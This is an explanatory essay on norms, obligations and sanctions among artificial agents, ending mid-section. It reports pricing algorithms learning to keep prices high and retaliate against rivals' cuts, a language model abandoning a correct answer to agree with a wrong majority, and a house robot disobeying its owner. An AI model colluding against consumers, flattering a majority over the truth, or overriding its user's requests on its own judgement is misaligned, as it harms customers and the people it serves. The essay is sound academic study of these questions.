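# Obligation and Sanction Among Artificial Agents, and What They Require of an Agent's Mind

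## Agents, norms and social control

A multi-agent system is a collection of computer programs or robots that act in the same environment, each with some control over its own behaviour. Examples include warehouse robots and trading programs on an exchange. Because such agents share space, equipment and information, one agent's actions can help or hinder another's work, so designers need a way to coordinate them. Since the 1990s, many designers have borrowed from human societies. They give agents norms, which are standards of behaviour for the members of a group, and often add sanctions, which penalise violations.

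The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished social order from social control. He defined social order as a stable, non-accidental pattern of interactions among agents that interfere with each other, where the pattern serves somebody's interests. It may serve the whole group, a few members or the system's designer, so an order can be bad for many of the agents in it. Social control is the continual, local work by which agents keep one another's behaviour in line with norms. Social order can exist without social control. For example, cars in a single-lane tunnel keep their sequence because they cannot overtake, so no driver has to correct another.

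### Reactive and cognitive agents

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an agent. A common definition, from Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents*, is a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there autonomously to meet its design objectives. By that standard a thermostat is an agent, since it senses the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, give a stricter definition, in which an agent controls its own actions and internal state, communicates with other agents, responds in time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

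Unlike ordinary software objects, agents control their own actions. When a program calls an object's public method, the object executes it, but an agent can decline a request. Wooldridge sums up the difference in a slogan: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." This difference matters for norms because there is little point in telling a system what it ought to do if the command already determines what it will do.

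A reactive agent uses built-in rules to select an action from its current input, with no explicit beliefs, goals or plans. Wooldridge writes the purely reactive case as a function from states of the environment to actions, *action*: S → A. An agent that uses its history has a function from sequences of states instead, *action*: S\* → A. Any purely reactive agent has an equivalent of the second kind that ignores all but the latest state. The reverse does not hold in general, because two different histories can end in the same state and call for different actions. A purely reactive agent cannot, for example, treat a second warning differently from a first if the two look the same when they arrive.

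Such agents can still do impressive things together. Wooldridge describes a design by Luc Steels for simulated robots that collect rock samples on a distant planet. A robot carrying a sample drops two crumbs at a time on its way back to base. A robot that senses crumbs picks one up and follows the trail outward. Trails to good sites therefore grow stronger while trails to empty sites fade, and the group performs close to the optimum in many situations, although no robot has a map or a plan. However, each robot decides on local information alone, so it takes a short-term view, and engineers have to find such rules largely by trial and error.

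A cognitive agent holds explicit beliefs and goals and uses them to choose its actions. The best-known design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the options it might pursue, and intentions are the options it has committed to. On each cycle, the agent revises its beliefs using new input, generates options, filters them into intentions and carries out an intention that it can act on immediately. Intentions persist from one cycle to the next, but the agent should drop an intention that it has achieved, can no longer achieve or no longer has a reason to pursue. How often it should reconsider its intentions depends on how fast its environment changes. In experiments that Wooldridge reports, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found that agents that never reconsidered did better in slowly changing environments, while agents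 that constantly reconsidered tended to do better in fast-changing ones.

The word "explicit" matters in this definition because people can describe almost anything as if it had beliefs. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one could describe as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is consistent but useless, since we already understand the mechanism. An agent counts as cognitive only if its program contains structures that stand for facts and goals, and consults them when it selects an action.

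Large language models are programs trained on text. Agents built on them can now plan and carry out long tasks, but they fit the scheme less neatly. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs onto such an agent's memory and its record of the state of the world, and intentions onto its structured plans, workflows and queued calls to software tools. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, are more sceptical. They argue that these systems typically lack explicit internal states and any mechanism of commitment, so observers can only infer intentions from behaviour, and that developers do not model norms in them. Both descriptions can be true of the same system, because a queue of tool calls is an explicit record but does not by itself commit the model to the plan or determine when the model should abandon it.

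### Norms, obligations and sanctions

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots shares one charger, and a robot whose battery is above 80% must leave the charger when another robot is waiting. This rule is a norm on most of the many definitions of the term. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) uses a dictionary definition, "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a deeper disagreement between authors who identify norms with recurrent, observable patterns of behaviour and authors who consider only beliefs and expectations about what people should do. Defining a norm as a standard of behaviour for the members of a group leaves open whether the members must represent it.

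Researchers agree more about the parts of a norm. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) draws on the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, for whom a complete prescription specifies the subjects, the action, the circumstances, and whether the action is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. In the charger rule, the subjects are the robots of the fleet, the action is leaving, and the circumstances are a battery above 80% and another robot in the queue. A robot alone in the world could have habits, but Andrighetto and colleagues would not call them norms, because norms regulate dealings between an individual and others.

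An obligation is what a norm requires of a particular agent. The charger norm applies to the whole fleet at all times, but it requires nothing of a robot at 60% charge, or of one at 95% when no other robot is waiting. A robot at 85% must leave the charger once another robot arrives (if a robot can have obligations at all). A prohibition is a requirement not to do something, and a designer could restate the charger norm as one: a robot must not occupy the charger above 80% while another robot waits. If a norm neither requires nor forbids an action, the agent may choose whether to do it.

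A sanction is a penalty that others impose in response to a violation. If a robot overstays at a charger and its battery overheats, it is harmed but not sanctioned. It is sanctioned if the fleet's manager deducts credits or the other robots refuse to yield to it next time. The penalty need not involve money or force; among people, a friend who fails to help may lose standing in the group. With artificial agents, it is less obvious who is penalized. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a house robot that is asked to bring its owner a third beer but goes to its charging station instead because its battery is low. The sanction in this example is a complaint to the manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement. This may well matter to the manufacturer, but it doesn't penalize the robot unless the robot's program gives complaints some weight.

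Conformity is behaviour that matches a norm, whatever produced it. Compliance also requires that the agent behaved this way because it took the norm into account. A robot at 85% that drives off because its next delivery is due conforms to the charger rule, but it does not comply if the rule played no part in its choice. Other authors use these terms differently. *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance* (Galoob and Hill, 2015) discusses *Explaining Norms*, a book by Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors that uses "compliance" for both cases and distinguishes following a norm from merely conforming to it. Someone who follows a norm justifies the action by the fact that the norm requires it. On that account, a robot that leaves purely to escape a penalty merely conforms, whereas under the definition of compliance above it complies, provided that it used the rule in working out that it would be penalised.

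Similarly, an agent may break a norm because it did not know of it, or it may know the norm and break it on purpose, which Slavkovik and colleagues call disobedience. In both cases, an observer at the charger sees a robot that has not moved.

### Three ways to secure order

A designer who wants the charger free at the right moments can try to make violation impossible, which researchers call regimentation. The standard example is a gate that opens only for passengers with a valid ticket, unlike a train that anyone can board but where passengers without a ticket risk meeting an inspector. Andrighetto and colleagues concede that even the gate is an imperfect example, since a determined passenger can break it down.

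Barriers suit prohibitions better than they suit demands for positive action. The charger could cut its current whenever the connected robot passes 80% and a sensor detects another in the queue. This would prevent robots from drawing power out of turn, but a robot that has stopped charging could still block the bay. To regiment departure as well, the designer would have to install something that pushes the robot out or build the robot so that it always leaves. Some norms cannot be enforced this way at all. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of returning library books within two weeks. They also describe a looser variant, in which the system lets an action go ahead, checks its condition later and reverses the action if the condition fails, much as a database undoes a conflicting update. Reversal works for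 database entries but cannot restore the ten minutes a waiting robot has lost.

Regimentation makes a system more predictable, but people usually expect it to make the system less flexible, because the designer must foresee every case in which the forbidden act would be right. If a switch enforces a limit on charging, a robot at 82% that needs 90% to carry medicine across town cannot get an exception. Slavkovik and colleagues add that deliberate violations can point to a fault in the norms. Designers lose that evidence if nobody can violate the rule. In their view, constraints suit artefacts that lack agency, whereas norms are for agents that can reason about them.

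The designer can instead state an obligation and leave the robots physically free to ignore it. The rule then works as what Boella and colleagues call a soft constraint. The system treats overstaying as a violation but doesn't prevent it, so it must also specify what happens after a violation. Announcing the rule affects the robots' behavior only if they already contain some process that responds to rules.

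The remaining method is to attach a sanction. Grossi and colleagues separate this from creating the obligation, since an obligation specifies how agents can reach the ideal, while a sanction gives them a motive to do so. Agents can still take the forbidden action, but the sanction changes what follows from it. Somebody must also detect the violation and impose the penalty, and either step can fail. Whether the threat deters depends on the size of the penalty, the chance of detection and what the robot gains by staying. Designers mix the methods. For example, a railway may have gates at the large stations and inspectors on the rural lines.

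### Three robots at the charger

Now put three robots of different design on the charger, one after another, each at 85% when a second robot arrives.

An engineer has built the wired robot so that two signals, a battery reading above 80% and a robot detected in the queue, together start its motors. It is a reactive agent and stores no representation of the rule, though the engineer may well have started from the rule. Wooldridge and Jennings describe a method, due to Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, in which a designer specifies an agent in logical statements and a compiler turns the specification into a circuit. All the symbols are handled during compilation, and the finished machine contains no symbols.

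The rule robot is a cognitive agent. It believes that robots charged above 80% must leave the charger when another is waiting, and that this rule applies to it. A belief that a norm is in force and applies to certain agents is a normative belief. This belief alone does not make the robot leave, because a BDI agent acts on intentions and can believe that a rule exists without caring about it. The robot also needs a step that turns acceptance of the rule into a goal of leaving. This is a normative goal, and it may have to compete with the goal of making a delivery.

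The penalty robot has the same normative belief, and it also believes that a robot which overstays loses credits. Its program treats credits as worth keeping, so the robot can compare leaving now with staying another ten minutes and losing credits.

All three robots may drive away at 85%, and the charger's log would show three identical departures, but they can respond differently when circumstances change. If the fleet's manager announces that the limit is now 90%, the rule robot and the penalty robot can revise a belief, while the wired robot keeps leaving above 80% until somebody alters its circuit. If the manager abolishes the penalty but keeps the rule, neither the wired robot nor the rule robot has any reason to behave differently. The penalty robot might stay if the credits were its only reason to leave.

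The usual definitions do not settle whether the wired robot is under an obligation to leave or merely does what its engineer wanted. Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system as one whose agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, which seems to exclude the wired robot. But they add that their definition presumes nothing about an agent's internal workings. Accounts that locate norms in the minds of the agents they bind may answer differently from accounts that look at the behaviour of the whole fleet.

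The other question is what abilities each mechanism requires of an agent. This applies to the robot that obeys a norm, the robot that violates it, and the robot in the queue, which has to notice that something has gone wrong before it can respond.

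## Whether a reactive agent can have an obligation

The case against saying that the wired robot has an obligation turns on the idea of violation. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An agent that has an obligation can violate it.
2. An agent violates an obligation, as opposed to merely failing to match it, only if it could have taken the norm into account.
3. A purely reactive agent cannot take a norm into account.
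4. A purely reactive agent therefore has no obligations. People can judge its behaviour by a norm, but the norm applies to it only from outside.

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a true norm "presupposes the possibility of intentional violation". In his account, a norm is a tool for influencing agents that have their own goals and make their own decisions, and it works by giving them new goals. If a designer has already removed the choice, the norm has nothing left to influence. He concludes that designers cannot hardwire an obligation. He also denies that accidental or mechanical conformity counts as obedience.

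### Testing the argument at the charger

Suppose three versions of the wired robot are each charged to 85% while another robot waits. The sound robot drives off. The faulty robot has dust on the sensor that detects the queue, so its motors never start. The two-reflex robot has no fault, but its engineer gave it a second reflex that makes it stand still whenever something moves close behind it, so that it does not run into people. This second reflex overrides the one that makes it leave, so on a busy afternoon the robot may block the charger for ten minutes.

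In a weak sense, all three can violate the charger rule, because each can end up in a state that the rule forbids. Even the sound robot can do so if dust gets on its sensor. This sense excludes almost nothing, since any machine can break. In a strong sense, violating a rule means knowingly going against it, which none of the three can do. But the strong sense already includes the requirement that the agent be able to take the norm into account, so it can't independently support that requirement. The two-reflex robot shows why the weak sense is not enough. Its design allows it to overstay, and it regularly does, but without defying the rule.

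The argument therefore depends on the difference between violating a norm and failing to match it. Castelfranchi explains this difference through responsibility: an agent is to blame for a violation if it could have acted differently and could have understood the consequences of its choice. The violation need not be intentional. A driver who speeds past a sign without reading it is still at fault, because she could have read it. The faulty robot meets neither condition. The two-reflex robot could have acted differently in a weak sense, since it would have left if nobody had been walking behind it, but in that sense a thermostat could also have left the heating off. Neither device could have understood that it was breaking a rule, because nothing inside it represents a rule.

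This affects what people can do about a breach. Somebody has to clean the faulty robot's sensor, and an engineer has to change which of the two reflexes takes priority. But if the rule robot overstays because it believes the rule exempts urgent deliveries, the fleet's manager can tell it that the rule does not, and the robot can act on this information without any repair.

Castelfranchi stresses that norms bind people who never agreed to them. Someone can refuse to do what a norm demands, but cannot cancel the duty. One can object that if a duty can bind an agent that rejects it, perhaps it can also bind an agent that cannot grasp it. His answer is that even a person who disobeys recognises the norm as a norm. This plausibly explains how norms influence people, but it does not prove that norms bind only those whom they can influence. The law sometimes holds people liable for harm that they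 could not have foreseen, though these are still people who can generally understand legal demands, which the wired robot never can. Accounts that define norms by the behaviour of a group do not require an agent to recognise the norm at all.

People also follow norms by reflex. An experienced driver stops at a red light without thinking about the law, and Castelfranchi describes this behaviour with the same kind of condition-action rule that moves the wired robot. He treats the reflex as a shortcut that normally grows out of a fuller process of recognising the norm and deciding to obey it. The driver can still return to that process. If an ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on, she may consider that crossing on red is prohibited and decide that it is better to cross. The wired robot has no such process to return to, though this difference shows only when something unusual happens.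 The test for obligation must therefore be whether an agent *could* take the norm into account. If the agent actually had to do so, the driver would have no obligation whenever she stopped by reflex. Castelfranchi adds that, for social order, it is enough that the driver behaves "as if" she had the norm in mind.

The claim that a reactive agent cannot take a norm into account depends on what taking a norm into account means. Suppose the charger broadcasts the current limit, and the robot's circuit compares its battery level with whatever number it receives. When the manager changes the limit from 80% to 90%, the robot changes its behaviour at once. It is still purely reactive, because its action depends only on its current input, yet it adjusts to what the rule requires. However, it would adjust in the same way to a number from a broken transmitter, and it cannot receive the demand and decline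 it. The claim fails if adjusting to the norm's content is enough, but if the agent must recognise the norm as a demand, the claim holds for this robot as well as the wired one. The broken transmitter case supports the stricter reading, because it shows that the robot responds only to the number, whether or not a rule lies behind it.

### Laws for programmers

If the charger rule applies to the wired robot only from outside, the obligation may belong to somebody else. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) presents a mathematical theory that can naturally be read this way. Its example is a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of a university department. A single programmer could not manage all the interactions, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little done. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed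 that everyone adopt some laws in advance, such as keeping to the right of a path. Each programmer would obey the laws and could assume that the others did too.

Their main example is a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, on which robots travel to destinations assigned at random times. The simplest traffic law sends every robot along one closed, snaking route through all the cells. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach an adjacent cell, so the time it needs grows with *n*². A better law requires robots that can detect others one cell away. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and adds rules for moving around inside the blocks. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes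 at most about *t* + 2*n*. The law needs no central controller, and the robots can still plan the order of their visits.

In the general theory, a constraint is a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ describes the states in which the law forbids it. For the charger, *a* would be staying and φ would be "my battery is above 80% and another robot is waiting". A social law is a set of these pairs, with at most one for each action. The theory also has a function that gives the possible next states for each state, action and law, and returns the empty set if the law forbids the action. The model therefore cannot represent a robot breaking the law or what would happen next.

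A plan in this theory assigns an action to every state, and it is legal if it never assigns a forbidden one. Wooldridge defines a purely reactive agent in the same form, S → A. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that once the designer has fixed a law, the result is an ordinary multi-agent system that "makes no reference to social laws". The designer does all the reasoning about the law beforehand, and it can be difficult. A stricter law makes other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer moves. The designer needs a law under which every robot can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other robots do. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding one is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows.

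The programmers in this picture can have obligations in the full sense, because a programmer who knows the law can still write a robot that drives on the left. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that this would not happen, and ended by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) noted that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. Designers can respond with regimentation, which means using software that prevents violation. Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, observes that agent-based techniques often rely heavily on it. Regimentation protects the order but also removes the programmer's chance to disobey.

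### As a constraint, a goal or an obligation

Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws illustrate the first of three ways of building a norm into an agent that Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi compared in their book *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995). A built-in constraint removes actions from the agent's repertoire, as in the wired robot. A built-in goal makes the agent want the result that the norm requires, but the agent treats this goal like any other, so it might want the charger to be free for others just as it wants to deliver parcels. A built-in obligation, as they call it, is an explicit mental object of a separate kind, such as the rule robot's normative belief. It leaves all actions available and does not automatically become a goal.

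Saam and Harrer (1999), in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, set out the comparison in a table, which comes to this:

| | Constraint | Goal | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | High: the agent always executes it | Low: a more urgent goal can displace it | Medium: the agent can give it up, but at a higher cost than an ordinary goal |
| Learning | None while the system runs | The designer adds new goals off-line | The agent can acquire normative beliefs while running and form goals from them |
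| What it can express | Prohibitions only | Prescriptions too, but every norm needs its own goal | Prescriptions and prohibitions |
| Repair | None | The agent can try other ways to reach the goal | The agent can revise its plans, as for any goal |
| Social control | Unnecessary | None | Agents have an interest in monitoring one another |

A snagged charging cable illustrates the entries on repair. The wired robot's motors keep pulling, but an agent with the goal of leaving can back up, free the plug and try again. The entries on social control depend on what an agent gives up to follow a rule. One that gives up charging time has a reason to care whether others do the same. Castelfranchi makes the stronger claim that an agent that accepts a norm adopts the goal that everyone the norm covers should follow it, so it is disappointed as well as surprised when others break it. An agent with an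 ordinary goal of leaving the charger has no such goal about its neighbours.

Two of the entries for constraints are too simple. A constraint can prescribe an action by forbidding all the others, although Conte and Castelfranchi held that constraints can only forbid. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's theory, every plan must choose some action in every state, and a law can forbid even doing nothing. If a robot at the charger can only stay or leave, forbidding it to stay makes it leave. Conte and Castelfranchi's objection holds when many actions are possible and the designer would have to rule out all but one of them in every situation. The other entry, high reliability, assumes that the hardware works and that no other reflex interferes. The two-reflex robot has no goals, yet it is as unreliable as an agent with competing goals, so becoming less dependable is not enough to give an agent an obligation.

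Obligations are only moderately reliable because they leave the agent a choice. Conte and Castelfranchi hypothesised that having this choice is worth the loss of reliability, because rigid routines can lead to stupid or self-destructive behaviour, and agents that merely imitate one another spread errors. "Unfortunately, we are far from being able to execute such a test", they wrote, and the simulation that made their work on norms well known among modellers did not test the hypothesis.

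### Order among food gatherers

Conte and Castelfranchi published the simulation in 1995. They placed 50 agents at random on a grid of 10 by 10 cells whose opposite edges join up, with 25 items of food. Each agent starts with a strength of 40, and each item adds 20. When an agent finishes an item, a new one appears in a random cell. Agents can see food one cell away and smell it two cells away. A step costs 1 unit of strength and an attack costs 4. Eating takes time, so a neighbour may attack an agent during its meal and carry off the food. Agents prefer free food if they can find it nearby. The designers gave them one of three rules for attacking:

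- A blind agent attacks any eater.
- A strategic agent attacks an eater only if the eater is no stronger than itself.
- A normative agent does not attack an eater that owns its food. An item belongs to an agent if it appeared in that agent's territory, meaning the cells next to it.

Hales (2002) writes in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* that normative agents also spare stronger opponents. Their rule would then be the strategic rule with one more condition.

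Each experiment consisted of 100 matches of 2,000 turns. Conte and Castelfranchi recorded the agents' average strength at the end, the standard deviation of strength within the population as a measure of inequality, and the number of attacks. The table gives their results for populations in which every agent had the same rule, as Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) reprinted them, together with two replications.

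| Measure | Experiment | Blind | Strategic | Normative |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strength | Original | 4287 | 4727 | 5585 |
| | Saam and Harrer | 4848 | 5962 | 7405 |
| | Hales | 3863 | 4134 | 4451 |
| Inequality | Original | 1443 | 1775 | 604 |
| | Saam and Harrer | 1690 | 1967 | 404 |
| | Hales | 1652 | 1880 | 479 |
| Attacks | Original | 9235 | 4634 | 3018 |
| | Saam and Harrer | 14134 | 5798 | 1809 |
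| | Hales | 15943 | 5120 | 940 |

In the original experiment, the normative population ended up 30% stronger than the blind one, with about a third as many attacks and less than half the inequality. Hales explains that blind agents do badly because, on a crowded grid, they can keep snatching an item from one another without anyone eating it. The strategic population is the most unequal because strong agents are rarely attacked and so grow stronger. Normative agents still fight, but only over food that the eater does not own.

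The ranking stayed the same when the order of play changed. In the original, all agents acted at once, so several could attack the same victim. Saam and Harrer let them act one after another, and Hales drew agents at random, so that some acted several times in a round and others not at all. The size of the advantage did change, with normative agents 53% stronger than blind ones in Saam and Harrer's version but only 15% stronger in Hales's.

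The normative agents did much worse in mixed company. When Conte and Castelfranchi divided the population equally between strategic and normative agents, the strategic half reached a strength of 5897 and the normative half 2634. Hales found a similar gap, 5384 against 2800. Normative agents went on sparing owners who would not spare them, since nothing in their program let them do otherwise. This is one answer to Shoham and Tennenholtz's question about rogue agents. (In later versions, agents could remember and report those who had robbed them.)

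Simple rules can therefore produce order, at least when every agent has the same ones. In Castelfranchi's terms, this is social order without social control, because no agent in these populations corrects another. But the experiment does not show that the agents have obligations. Saam and Harrer point out that the norm was a built-in constraint. A normative agent checks who owns the food before attacking, much as a strategic agent checks who is stronger. Nothing in the program marks the first check as respect for a norm and the second as prudence.

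No agent in the simulation can violate the ownership rule, because normative agents cannot break it and blind and strategic agents were never subject to it. Saam and Harrer make the second point about a later version of the model, which counts agents that ignore ownership as cheaters. They argue that a norm has to be imposed on agents before they can violate it. In their own version, one group punishes attacks by the other, but they concede that this version also treats the norm as a built-in constraint. Punishing an agent does not by itself give it a representation of the rule it broke.

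Saam and Harrer also questioned whether the ownership rule makes societies more equal. They had agents reproduce in pairs and die, leaving their combined strength to two children. The normative population was again the most equal when the children inherited equal shares, but it became the most unequal when one child took 90%. In further experiments, food that landed on an agent's cell was worth more if the agent was already strong. The table shows inequality in the four unequal set-ups, with its ratio to average strength in brackets.

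| Set-up | Blind | Strategic | Normative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One child inherits 90% | 7662 (1.58) | 9304 (1.56) | 11392 (1.54) |
| Strong agents get slightly richer food | 4832 (0.90) | 6070 (0.78) | 2275 (0.27) |
| Strong agents get much richer food | 7651 (1.15) | 8453 (0.96) | 7879 (0.87) |
| Strong agents get richer food and can eat it all at once | 192707 (0.78) | 224561 (0.80) | 331122 (0.39) |

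Saam and Harrer concluded that the rule increases inequality in most unequal societies. Measured by standard deviation, the normative population was the most unequal in two of the four set-ups, slightly more unequal than the blind population in a third, and far more equal than either alternative in the fourth. They warned that the extreme values in the last row should be treated with caution. Standard deviation also tends to grow as everyone gets stronger, and normative populations were the strongest in every case. Relative to average strength, the normative population was the most equal in all four set-ups, though only barely under unequal inheritance. The figures support the more limited conclusion that under some conditions the rule widens the absolute gap between strong and weak agents while raising the average.

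The normative agents applied the same ownership test under all of these conditions. If inheritance turned a rule that had narrowed the gaps into one that protected large fortunes, they could not notice the change, and they could not give up the rule unless somebody reprogrammed them.

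## Norms defined by group behaviour

Unlike Castelfranchi, who looks for norms in the minds of the agents they govern, other researchers identify norms by what a group does and leave open how its members think. This approach grew out of the study of animals. The idea that only humans have norms has run through almost all of Western philosophy since Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity*, though a growing literature now disputes it.

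That dispute stalled because researchers could not agree on what kind of mind a norm requires. Some thought an animal must represent rules, while others thought it must want to enforce them for their own sake or share goals with its group. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bystanders who punish a wrong done to somebody else. Sceptics took the apparent rarity of such punishment among chimpanzees as evidence that they have no norms. But some theories of human norms give bystander punishment only a minor role, and on those theories its rarity proves little.

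Research on animal culture had the same problem in the 1990s, when sceptics insisted that culture requires teaching and imitation. Researchers then began to count any socially inherited behaviour as a basic form of culture and to study the mechanism afterwards. They have since found cultural practices in species from chimpanzees to fruit flies.

### Patterns that others keep in place

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), proposed a similar change for norms. Their basic concept is the normative regularity, a pattern of conformity in a community that persists because of how members respond to those who conform and those who do not. Queuing is an example, since people stay in line partly because others will object if someone pushes in. Savannah animals that gather at one watering hole in the dry season also show a pattern, but thirst explains it.

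The responses can be rewards or penalties, and they need not be deliberate. If an animal's unusual behaviour startles others into avoiding that animal, this may be enough to discourage the behaviour.

Members of a group can conform to a norm without representing any rule. Westra and Andrews describe someone who stands still on an escalator where everyone else walks. People jostle him, he comes to associate standing with being jostled, and he starts to walk. In another of their examples, skiers stay on the marked runs because the runs lead to the chairlift and the car park. The ski patrol knows the rule and scolds anyone who leaves the runs, but a skier may conform without having heard of it. Conforming to a norm and enforcing it can therefore require quite different abilities.

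Researchers can test whether a pattern depends on such responses by watching what bystanders do, or by checking whether animals conform less when they are alone. In one experiment that Westra and colleagues discuss, a high-ranking female chimpanzee learned to exchange one type of token for carrots. Most of her subordinates discovered that they could exchange another type for grapes, which they preferred, but they kept choosing the carrot token. Westra and colleagues suggest also letting the chimpanzees choose in private. If their choices changed, that would point to social pressure. Many animal traditions have not yet been tested this way, so they remain candidates for norms.

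The definition also excludes some orderly groups. Conte and Castelfranchi's food gatherers, for example, had no normative regularity, because no agent corrected another.

### Three tests for artificial agents

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, November 2026) adapts this definition to artificial agents, mainly language models, whose internal workings are too poorly understood for anyone to look for a norm there. In their account, agents maintain a pattern socially only if three conditions hold. The agents must be able to affect one another. Each must have a stake, something it acts as if it cares about, so that threatening that stake changes what the agent does. And the agents must be able to affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment.

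Anagnou and Salge add a further requirement, that similar groups could have settled on a different pattern. Driving on the right is the textbook example, since the left would work as well. They also cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, where landowners and labourers within a village almost all divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The definition yields three tests:

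1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour become less varied across the population?
2. **Social maintenance.** If the agents lose their means of affecting one another's stakes, does the pattern disappear? A pattern that survives can still pass if members of the same community maintained it earlier, since people continue to follow some norms after enforcement stops.
3. **Multiple equilibria.** If the system runs many times under similar conditions, does it settle on different patterns?

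A pattern that fails the second test may be what Anagnou and Salge call environmental scaffolding, like the gathering at the watering hole. If it passes the second test but fails the third, they call it social scaffolding, in which the agents push one another towards an outcome that the structure of their interaction has already fixed.

### A trading race and a price war

Their example of social scaffolding, which relies on a 2015 analysis by the economist Eric Budish and two co-authors, is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon reduced it to 8.5. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, and a firm without rivals would have no reason to pay for it. But in all these markets, firms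 race towards the highest speed that current technology allows. If the firms held back, the first to invest in speed would beat the rest, who have no way to punish it.

Anagnou and Salge contrast this race with the pricing algorithms that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied in a simulated market. Two firms repeatedly set prices at the same time, each using a Q-learning algorithm. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every price it could charge in every situation. With 15 possible prices, and a situation defined by the two prices charged last time, the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price *p* in situation *s*, the algorithm updates one entry:

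*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just made, and the last term is the best estimate for the new situation *s*′, discounted by δ because it lies in the future. The learning rate α sets how much the new information counts. The algorithm tries prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. Nobody programmed the algorithms to collude, and they could not communicate.

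The algorithms still learned to keep prices high. Their profits averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), depending on the learning settings. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the long-run profits of the firm that made it. Outcomes also varied across the 1,000 runs of the main experiment, which all used identical settings. Just over a quarter ended with both firms charging the same constant price, while the rest ended with unequal prices, cycles or both. Anagnou and Salge attribute the difference from the trading race to sanctions: the pricing algorithms can punish one another, and they can reach many outcomes.

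Calvano and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the second test. Algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish a past price cut, made only modest gains over competitive pricing. However, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that algorithms without memory can sometimes sustain high prices, a result economists call "spurious" collusion. High prices alone therefore do not show that the firms are disciplining each other.

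Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute the punishment explanation more directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms, stopped the learning, and reproduced the price war by forcing one algorithm to cut its price. But when they forced one algorithm to *raise* its price, the other cut its price in 960 of the pairs, as if it had been undercut. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from every possible situation. A one-period cut usually lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan for departing from the usual price would have raised an algorithm's profits by 17.5% on average. The algorithms had never learned to try it. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) keeps the punishment explanation but relies on Calvano and colleagues' experiment, so it does not answer these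 findings.

This makes the pricing algorithms a less secure example of a norm. If they keep prices high because they never discovered a better plan, the threat of a rival's response does not sustain those prices. Rivals' responses may still have shaped the prices during training, and tests run after the algorithms have stopped learning cannot rule this out. The third test's result is also unstable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 100 or 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, all pairs ended up in nearly the same place, much like the trading firms.

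They also found that when they matched algorithms from different pairs, the gap between the prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%. They conclude that the high price is a convention of the pair, not a strategy that belongs to either algorithm alone. This fits the group-level approach well, because an observer who examined only one algorithm would miss the convention.

### Two experiments with language models

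Anagnou and Salge apply their definition to two published experiments. In the first, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted Solomon Asch's studies of conformity. They gave a language model a question it could answer correctly on its own, but first showed it several other participants all giving the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the majority's answer. Anagnou and Salge conclude that this is not a norm. The other participants were only lines of text in the prompt, so they could not respond to the model or affect anything it had a stake in. The model may have picked up a stake in agreement from its training data, but nobody in the experiment could affect that stake.

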